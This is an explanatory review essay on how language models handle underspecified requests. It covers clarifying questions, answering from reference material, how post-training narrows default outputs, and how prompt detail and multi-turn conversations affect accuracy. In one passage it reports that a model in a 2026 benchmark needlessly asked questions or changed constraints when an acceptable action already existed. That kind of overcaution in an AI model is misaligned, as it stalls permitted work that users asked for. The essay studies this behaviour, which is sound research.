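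Tools that treat disagreement between sampled programs as the sign of an unclear request have the same problem. Richter and Papadakis simulated one with GPT-4.1-mini, which asked a question only when its sampled programs behaved differently. On the ambiguous MBPP exercises, questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it achieved with the original descriptions. For 23.0% of the exercises, it returned a wrong program without asking anything. Its questions were also based on differences between its own programs, so if two wrong programs differed only in how they treated an empty list, it would ask about empty lists.

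This consistency is compatible with the instability that Yang and colleagues found, because a model can make the same choice every time it receives a prompt and a different one after a small edit or an update. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a similar shift with no known edit or update. At a setting meant to make outputs repeatable, nine of ten answers to one test case received the same verdicts on the first day. When Mohammadi repeated the test six days later, all three new answers received the opposite verdicts.

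### When the source covers only part of the question

Mohammadi's pilot, from November 2026, looked at a different kind of gap, in the reference material that organizations supply to many assistants. This material may cover only part of what a person asks. For example, a newcomer to the UK might ask whether they must pay the immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. In one test, the material stated that the surcharge was payable and that family members had the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but not what that entitlement was. A model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for everyone, which the material didn't establish.

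Mohammadi used five such three-part questions, about UK immigration, studying abroad and software. Each had six versions of the material, covering one, two or all three parts. Mohammadi ran these 30 cases five times on two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. A model judge marked each part of each answer separately. Any factual claim about an uncovered part counted as unsupported, even if it was true or hedged.

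With only the reference material and a line calling the model an advisory assistant, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added a brief instruction that began "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to say when the material didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama then left 7% of the covered parts unanswered.

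This points to habit more than inability, because the instruction wouldn't have worked so well if the models couldn't distinguish which parts the material covered. "Use only this material" was in effect an unstated requirement of the kind Yang and colleagues studied, and the models met it far more often once the prompt stated it. The habit wasn't necessarily a fault, since the original prompt didn't rule out adding information from outside the document, and a person who supplies one may be happy for the model to do that.

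The finding may not carry over to other omissions. A model can compare a question with a document and find that the document never mentions healthcare costs. But when Maya asks for a toast without mentioning her gratitude to Tom, the model has nothing comparable to check. Instructing it not to guess her wishes would encourage caution but wouldn't identify what she left out.

Even with the instruction, some answers also overstated the material, an error that is harder to notice. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became a statement that the required score was 6.5. The original judge, Claude Haiku, was also one of the models tested. It found added claims of this and other kinds in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's. When Mohammadi switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the figures rose to 17% and 19%.

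Changing the judge barely affected the main result. With the instruction, unsupported claims about parts the material didn't cover still fell from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama. The change did erase the overall lead that Claude had over Llama without the instruction. The study is a pilot that tested two fairly small models on 30 cases by one writer and checked the judges against one person's labels. Claude's score with the instruction was near-perfect, so the cases are too easy to separate stronger models. The material was also incomplete but never misleading. Mohammadi cites an earlier experiment on small models in which an instruction to abstain worked when evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading.

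### When silent gap-filling is what the user wants

Users don't want a model to raise every omission. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, treats an omission as harmless when the writer and the reader share the background needed to fill it in. In practice, it checks whether most models implement the unstated requirement anyway. If they do, that is a reasonable sign that the prompt implies the requirement, but models can also share a default that the user would reject.

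A gap can also be harmless because filling it would not change what the model should do. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group choosing an apartment when one of their preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. More generally, the model can act without asking if one action would be acceptable under every set of preferences that fits the request.

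Recent models can miss that a problem already has an acceptable action and needlessly ask a question or change the constraints. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 4,320 problems, half of which already had an acceptable action. It made 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 of them on problems where it should have acted. The benchmark listed asking and changing the constraints as explicit options, which may have encouraged their use. On another set of paired problems, spelling out the required form of the response in the prompt raised the share of pairs with both decisions right from 76.7% to 98.3%.

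Some users deliberately give broad instructions and leave the details to the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, calls them "vague requesters." A more common type of user kept a steady goal and corrected the details. In sessions with the agent Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was much the same when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Some of this pushback concerned bugs, so it doesn't measure how often the agent guessed wrong, but it suggests that people who delegate the work still have opinions about the result.

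A survey of 289 US adults found a similar pattern. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked about imagined tasks and found that people were more willing to hand over travel and communication to AI than matters of physical or mental health. In their written answers, people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

Having the final say protects users only if they can recognize a bad choice. Maya can safely let a model decide where the train story goes in her toast, because she will read the draft before the wedding and can move the story. But suppose a student asks an admissions assistant whether a 70% average is good enough. If the university's material doesn't mention grades and the assistant supplies a plausible cutoff, the student can't tell that the cutoff didn't come from the university.

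## Where do a model's default choices come from?

A model's default choices come partly from the text it learns to predict and partly from post-training, which tends to make common answers even more common. These defaults can be very rigid. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that received the request "Tell me a joke about cars" five times and answered each time that the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road.

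### Common text comes first

After the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Call this π_ref(y|x), where "ref" stands for reference, because post-training uses this original model as its starting point. For an open prompt, the distribution is in effect a mixture over everything the writer might have meant:

π_ref(y|x) = Σ P(i|x) · P(y|x, i)

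Here i is again a possible intent. Common intents and common ways of expressing them contribute most to the sum. Many people have written a toast about love as a journey, because it would suit almost any couple, but very few have written one about a sister who never let anyone look after her. The probabilities also reflect what the people who wrote the training data wanted, which may differ from what the assistant's users want.

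A model trained only to predict text would give common answers often, but not every time. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a toast about love's journey, 0.3 to a comic toast about how the couple met, and 0.2 to a toast thanking the new spouse. If Maya asked 100 times, she would get the thank-you toast about 20 times.

### How post-training sharpens the choice

In a common form of post-training, a reward model learns from raters' comparisons to give each response a score r(x, y). Training then looks for a new model π that earns high scores without moving too far from the original:

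maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

The best possible π has a simple form, for which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Define

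π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the whole objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. So the optimum is the original model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

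That exponential magnifies small differences. If 55% of raters prefer one response to another, the standard model of preferences gives it a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, its odds over the other response grow by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the two started out equally likely, the preferred response would end up at 88% and the other at 12%. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes this amplification of slight majorities and uses the term "default collapse" for when it concentrates a model's answers to neutral prompts on one perspective.

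Zhang and colleagues add a second source of sharpening, which they call typicality bias. They propose that raters favor familiar text even when it is no better. If r_true is the real usefulness of a response and α is the strength of the bias, the reward becomes

r = r_true + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β)

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. With α = β, the exponent is 2. Squaring probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which total 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

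With a precise request, r_true can outweigh the effect of the exponent. Suppose Maya asks for a toast that thanks Tom, and this raises r_true/β by 3 for the toast that thanks him. Its weight rises from 0.04 to 0.04 × e³, or about 0.80.

| Type of toast | Original model | After post-training, vague request | After post-training, precise request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love as a journey | 50% | 66% | 22% |
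| How the couple met | 30% | 24% | 8% |
| Thanks to the new spouse | 20% | 11% | 70% |

In practice, a precise prompt would also change π_ref, because a request to thank Tom makes a toast thanking him a more likely continuation. The example keeps π_ref fixed to isolate the effect of the reward.

Maya cares a lot about which of these toasts she gets, even when she types only five words. But raters see only the prompt, so the "true" reward in the formula is at best an average over the people who might have sent it. That average can be the same for every toast even when each person has a strong preference.

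### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used two base models (models before post-training) to measure how predictable each response was. Raters tended to judge the more predictable response more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. A response's chance of being rated the more helpful of the pair rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

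In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues couldn't match those responses on correctness, and because one of the datasets contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

Equally correct answers in HelpSteer can still differ in other ways. Predictable text may be clearer, for example, which would have given raters a good reason to find it more helpful.

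The estimated α also can't go straight into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictability as an average per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The experiment is good evidence that raters tend to prefer familiar text, but it doesn't establish that this preference causes most of the narrowing.

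With the paper's prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. The idea is that even a model that always gives its most likely answer can be useful if its most likely answer to the new request is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time.

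So post-training hasn't erased the alternatives. But Verbalized Sampling would work whatever had made the model favor one answer, so its success isn't specific evidence for typicality bias. The stated probabilities may also matter less than the request for several answers. When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, requests for a single joke scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01, although its lead over plain lists was larger for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list.

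### Different models, similar defaults

Different models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request, which would be unexpected if each company's training produced its own arbitrary habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, with 50 answers from each model to each request. The study converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one case, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

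These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still scored above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody had collected human answers to the same requests for comparison.

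The critique also partly supports the case for strong defaults. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so defaults on other topics may be weaker.

Stories show default choices more concretely, because researchers can count words instead of relying on embeddings. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story." Just over half of the stories included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Overall, 88.3% of the stories contained at least one word from a list of just 11.

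These choices are not simply the most common ones in the training data. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in contemporary novels. It appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 53 even in the stories used to post-train OLMo 3, an open model whose training data is public. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 training stories contained any of the 11 words.

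This counts against the simplest version of the two-stage account, in which post-training just exaggerates whatever people write most. It doesn't rule out sharpening, because the formula depends on how likely Elias is after the prompt "Write a story," which may differ greatly from how often the name appears in all fiction. Sharpening can also make a small lead much larger. With an exponent of 5, a name with a probability of 2% would become 32 times as likely as one with 1%. Another possibility, which Hamilton and Mimno suggest but haven't tested, is that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

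### Which stage of training narrows the choices?

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. If typicality bias in preference data were the main cause of narrow defaults, most of the variety in the model's answers should remain after supervised fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues followed one 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through post-training and measured the diversity of its poems. The diversity score fell from 45.4% in the original model to 20.8% after fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came during fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any preferences.

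Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3 that went through similar stages with different data. They averaged the diversity of answers across 15 tasks:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Diversity left after fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
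| RL-Zero | Skips this stage | Skips this stage | 93% |

The Think version learned from the worked answers of only two other models and lost most of its variety at once. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and a larger share of its loss came during preference training. This comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its own attempts, and kept nearly all its variety. For Think and Instruct, reinforcement learning was the final stage and used no KL penalty, so the formula above doesn't describe it directly.

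Findings from other studies differ on which training stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training removed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. These results are compatible if the variety of the training examples matters more than the stage.

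Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They labeled the training texts by topic and other content, then fine-tuned the model without letting it learn which labels the examples favored. They intended the model to learn how to answer while keeping its original range of subjects. On a story-writing test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning had removed. This is strong evidence that models pick up a narrow choice of content from their fine-tuning examples.

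In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found narrowing in a model with no preference training. They asked models to choose at random according to stated probabilities and measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1. For Mistral 7B, whose developer describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning only, the error rose from 0.20 before post-training to 0.45 after. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the original model to 0.44 at the end.

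The effect can be extreme. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it picked the 0.5 option 98% of the time. In the worked example, sharpening the same probabilities that much would take an exponent of about 8.

Preferences may still play a part in fine-tuning. The example answers for both Think and Instruct came largely from other companies' models, which had already been through post-training. A taste for familiar text could therefore pass from one model's raters into another model's examples. Such copying would also help explain why different companies' models share defaults, and Jiang and colleagues list it as one possible cause.

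### Raters, developers and the average user

Sharpening explains why a model repeats the same choice, but not why it makes a choice instead of asking. One proposed reason is that raters often judge a single answer at a time. A finished toast then looks more helpful than a question about the bride, even if the question would have led to a better toast. (A later section examines the evidence.)

Most raters also judge answers to prompts they didn't write. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each answer and found that people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. A reward model may therefore score one of two equally good answers higher for no good reason, and training will amplify the difference. This would create a default even if nobody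 preferred familiar text.

Developers' goals also affect a model's defaults. Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay by a researcher who trains language models, argues that companies optimize for "the average user" and that this suppresses unusual styles. It also says that people who write training data are often paid per item, which discourages slow, complex writing. The essay offers no measurements, but training models toward chosen styles would be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that models meet unstated format requirements more often than other unstated requirements.

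The evidence only partly separates these explanations. Mistral's results show that preference ratings can't be the only direct cause, and the experiment with content labels supports the view that narrow examples are a major one. Lighthouses appear in the writing of different companies' models, so each company's private style guide is unlikely to be responsible, though companies may have similar goals. To isolate the effect of using outside raters, researchers could train two models on the same responses, one with ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and one with ratings from strangers.

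### Are defaults what most users want?

A narrow default can be a sensible response to uncertainty about what people want. Suppose 70% of the people who send a prompt want one kind of answer, 30% want another, and each person gets only one answer. A model that always gives the first kind satisfies 70% of them, while one that varies its answers in the same proportions satisfies 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

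Post-training makes answers better in other ways. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of their diversity in creative writing, but a model judge rated their stories above the original model's more than 97% of the time. This measures apparent quality, and the original model was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow requests.

The argument for a fixed default also assumes that most people want it. It is hard to believe that half the people who ask for a story want a lighthouse in it. They may not object to one, but the default that training produced doesn't reflect a popular demand.

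When the fixed default matches what the majority wants, the other 30% get the wrong kind of answer however many times they ask. With the varied model, someone in that group who asked three times would have a 66% chance of getting the right kind at least once (1 − 0.7³).

The most likely guess can also be the wrong one if its failures are serious enough. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products unless it learns that the user is vegan. Suppose 5% of users are vegan, and a vegan recipe would mildly disappoint everyone else. The usual default is then the better choice unless failing a vegan is more than 19 times as bad as mildly disappointing another user (95 ÷ 5). That seems unlikely for a dinner idea. But if the 5% had a dangerous allergy to an ingredient in the most popular recipe, that recipe could easily be the wrong default.

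Users can usually override a default by stating what they want, as when a vegan mentions being vegan, and this makes the default much less harmful. But the training that creates a default can also make it harder to override. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favor one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual choice over the interests of the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all neutral questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction.

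The training was deliberately one-sided, so commercial models may lose much less of the ability to follow the opposite instruction. When the researchers trained their models only to recognize which answer expressed which view, the models regained much of this ability and mostly kept their defaults.

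## Does a more detailed prompt give a better result?

Adding detail is the obvious way to override a model's defaults, and in most experiments it improves the result. But the extra words may state what the user wants or only suggest how to do the task. If Maya adds that she wants to thank Tom, she is stating part of her intent, while "List Leila's best qualities before you start writing" is advice on method. Either addition might improve the toast, but an improvement from the advice wouldn't show that the model had lacked information about her intent.

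Studies that add detail to a prompt step by step often mix facts about the request with hints for the task. Checking what the longer prompts contained helps in interpreting the results.

### Mathematics, logic and decisions

In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) tested 30 reasoning problems at three levels of detail. GPT-4 wrote each problem in a detailed form, averaging 124 tokens, and then rewrote it twice in more general terms, which cut the average to 57. GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini answered every version, and GPT-3.5 checked their answers against an answer key.

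| Type of problem | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| Understanding code | 48% | 62% | 77% |
| Common sense | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Decisions | 52% | 55% | 54% |

Kim's instruction for making a problem vaguer was to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints." Guidance is a hint, while a constraint is often a fact needed to find the answer. Suppose the problem is to find how long a 120-liter tank takes to empty at 8 liters a minute. Removing the advice to divide the volume by the rate makes it slightly harder, but removing the rate makes it impossible. The scores don't separate the effect of losing a hint from the effect of losing a necessary fact.

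In the same experiment, adding "Let's think step by step," a hint that contains no facts, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60% to 72% on vague prompts and from 83% to 90% on detailed ones. The gap between vague and detailed prompts shrank only from 23 points to 18, so general encouragement to reason can't make up for most of what the vague prompts lacked. The detailed prompts may still have helped by including more specific hints.

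Kim suggests that detail helped little with decisions because it can constrain open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a dilemma often has several defensible answers. If the answer key accepts only one, a fuller description won't necessarily lead the model to it. The study also had only six problems of each type, and nobody checked the problems or the key by hand. Kim advises treating the differences as directional.

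### Code

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the amount of detail in smaller steps. They used HumanEval's 164 short Python problems and 120 scientific programming problems from ParEval, a harder benchmark. Half of the ParEval problems require OpenMP, a system for dividing work among processors.

GPT-4.1 read a correct solution to each problem and described it step by step. A smaller model then condensed this description into summaries of 10 to 200 words. The barest prompt had no description at all, only the first line of the function, which gives its name and inputs, and any setup code. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one of eight models tested:

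| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval with OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full step-by-step description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| The benchmark's original wording | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, the score reached 79.9% with 50 words and 86.0% with 100. It changed little after that, and the drop at the end amounts to about ten problems. On the OpenMP problems, the score kept rising up to the full description.

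The early rise on HumanEval probably comes mostly from telling the model what the function should do. Without a description, the model has to guess this from the function's name. The original prompt already explains it, and replacing that explanation with step-by-step instructions made almost no difference.

ParEval's original wording usually states the goal too. One problem is to compute the "prefix sum" of a list, meaning its running totals, and the original wording includes an example. A 25-word summary written for the OpenMP version instead gives the steps of dividing the list into chunks, adding up each chunk and combining the results. Someone who wants running totals may not care how the program computes them. Most of the gain from 66.7% to 96.7% therefore seems to come from help with solving the problem. Some of it may come from clarifying what the user wants, because longer descriptions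 also covered more unusual inputs, and users may care how a program handles those.

The near-perfect score was also partly a result of how the experiment was set up. Zi and colleagues required this same model to solve the problems at least 80% of the time when given the full descriptions, and they edited or regenerated 25 ParEval descriptions that didn't meet that threshold.

A short prompt that covered everything worked better than a longer one with gaps. When paragraphs were deleted at random until 80% were left, the model solved 74.7% of the HumanEval problems, fewer than with a 50-word summary of the whole description.

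### Questions that people really asked

*What Users Leave Unsaid* comes closer to isolating intent, because its vague prompts came from real people. It collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the asker had left implicit, and three people checked the rewrites. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about how to remove the metal fitting left after taking down a white ceiling hook.

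The rewrites raised the scores of all six models tested, by 7.8 to 21.7 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web while it answered the original questions raised its score by 7.6 points, less than the rewrites did without search. A model can't search effectively until it has worked out what the person is asking about.

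However, the rewrites also described what was in the images. The person who asked about the ceiling had already supplied that information by attaching a photo, so the rewrite interpreted part of the image for the model. This may be why the smallest models gained most. Another rewrite named the video game in a screenshot, *Genshin Impact*, which the asker presumably knew but hadn't said. Recognizing the game was also part of the challenge, so the gains are best treated as an upper estimate of what stating the intent would achieve. The researchers had also removed questions that older models answered well, and rewriting those easier questions may improve the answers less.

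Some of the benefit of detail comes from supplying missing facts about the request rather than hints. This accounts for the early part of the HumanEval curve and some of the improvement on image questions, and it might account for Kim's results on mathematics, but it mostly doesn't explain the later gains on ParEval. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is still cleaner evidence, because everything they left out was a property they wanted in the output, though they also found with their longest prompts that stating every requirement has a drawback.

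### Is sensitivity to wording really a lack of detail?

Researchers have often found that small changes in wording can change a model's accuracy considerably. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from underspecified test prompts. Many studies give a model a text to classify without telling it what to do. Given only a film review, with no instruction to answer "positive" or "negative," the model may write more about the film instead.

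Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts per task with ten that stated the task and listed the possible answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, the detailed prompts raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B (before post-training) from 43.6% to 57.0%. The standard deviation across the ten prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6, so accuracy barely depended on the exact wording. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 85.4% and the standard deviation fell from 7.3 points to 4.3. But for sorting news articles by topic, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.9%.

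The way researchers score such tests makes the problem worse. They often compare how probable the model finds each possible answer as its next word, and count the most probable one as its choice. With minimal prompts, these probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹, so the researchers were ranking answers that the model would almost never have given, and a slight rewording could easily change the order. Prompts that made the answer words more probable also tended to produce more accurate answers, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.76 in three models.

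To find out whether the model had worked out the answer anyway, Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the numbers inside each of the model's layers. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that minimal prompts hardly affected these internal representations and that the problem arose mainly in the final layers, which would mean the model had the answer but didn't output it. In a revised version, with seven datasets instead of three, the difference was still small on simple classification tasks, but on multiple-choice questions the classifiers were about 10% less accurate when the prompt was minimal. A missing instruction can therefore interfere with both how a model works out an answer and how it states it.

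Showing the model examples also helped. With two examples of each answer, the minimal prompts for exam questions averaged 60.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Examples can specify a task without describing it. All of these results come from fairly small open models.

Some sensitivity remains even when nothing is missing. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain how this can happen. Let x and x′ be two prompts with the same meaning, represented as lists of numbers, and let f be the log probability of a particular next token. For small differences,

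f(x′) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · (x′ − x)

The gradient ∇f(x) describes how much f changes when each number representing the prompt changes slightly. The size of its product with x′ − x can't exceed ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x′ − x‖, the steepness of f multiplied by the distance between the prompts. Two prompts can mean the same to a person and still be far apart numerically, so this limit isn't necessarily small. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically affected the scores for the next token more than the question itself did. Clearer instructions can reduce a model's sensitivity to wording but can't eliminate it.

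### The same details, all at once or in pieces

The timing of details matters too. Average scores fell by 25 points when the simulated user in the experiment by Laban and Hayashi revealed instructions piece by piece. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting. Scores fell even when the conversation had only two turns. (The paper also reports an average fall of 39%, which averages the percentage that each model lost on each task.)

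If anything, the scoring favored the conversations. A model given the instruction in pieces could answer after each one, and its best attempt counted, while a model given the full instruction had only one attempt.

Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into ability and reliability. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which represents what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

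U = percentile₉₀(S) − percentile₁₀(S)

When the details came in pieces rather than all at once, aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya's good drafts score 95 and her bad ones 70 when she gives all the details at once. If she gave them in pieces, similar changes would lower the good drafts to about 81 and the bad ones to about 28.

The measure exaggerates this contrast. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model succeeds ten times out of ten with the full instruction and five times out of ten in conversation, its 90th percentile score, and so its measured aptitude, is 100 in both cases, while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. The split shows that the models could often still do the task, so trying again may help, but not that they had lost little ability in any broader sense.

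Laban and Hayashi attribute the fall partly to models answering too early. If Maya first types "Write me a wedding toast," the model guesses the missing details and writes one about love as a journey. When she then mentions Tom and the train, it may insert them into that toast instead of starting again. These guesses stay in the conversation alongside her actual requirements, and the model can treat both as things she asked for.

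When a user gives instructions over several messages, repeating the details recovers only part of the drop in score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got the full instructions at once and 59.1% when they were spread over a conversation. The score rose to 76.6% when the simulated user restated everything in a final message, but only to 65.3% when the user repeated all the earlier details at every turn.

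### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average fall had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. When a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarize all the user's requests, then starting a new chat with that summary.

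*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six types of task but scored only the final answer. Giving the instruction in pieces instead of all at once lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. The two newest models lost less than GPT-4o, but their drops were still clear. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so a model's score on complete requests is an imperfect guide to how well it does in conversation.

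They also tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged," and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss. But the effect varied greatly by task. Scores rose 22 points for commands to other software. They fell 13 points for code, perhaps because an early draft of a program often contains work worth keeping.

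On tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since the models' results sometimes varied even at the least random setting. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly found that removing earlier replies recovered part of the loss on mathematics problems. It seems that a model's early guesses cause some of the failures, but that deleting everything it wrote is too crude a remedy.

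*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that letting a model search for relevant documents improved answers overall, but every search method still did worse, on average, when questions arrived in pieces. Rewording a question as conversational fragments changed which documents the search found, even when the fragments kept the full meaning.

In all these experiments, the simulated user had a fixed intent from the start. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* tested models with users who revise a detail or switch tasks partway through. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower than when the model received the final request in a single message, with DeepSeek V3.2 on database questions among the worst cases. On software repairs, agents such as GPT-5.1 often used up their 100 allowed actions before finishing. People who discover what they want by talking to the model can't avoid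 such changes by writing a better first prompt, though they could start a new chat once they know.

### Stories

Unlike most of the tasks so far, creative writing usually has no correct answer or reference to compare with, so it is harder to tell what extra detail has improved. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) tested a restricted form of it in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* They removed one to three sentences from short stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and asked 20 open models to fill the gap. GPT-4.1-mini rated the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and coherence, and automatic measures compared them with reference text.

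| Instructions | Average quality (1 to 5) | Similarity to reference (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the text with a gap | 3.70 | 0.298 |
| One general instruction | 3.76 | 0.345 |
| A paragraph of sub-tasks | 3.80 | 0.348 |
| The sub-tasks as a bulleted list | 3.78 | 0.344 |
| The list plus worked examples | 3.64 | 0.295 |

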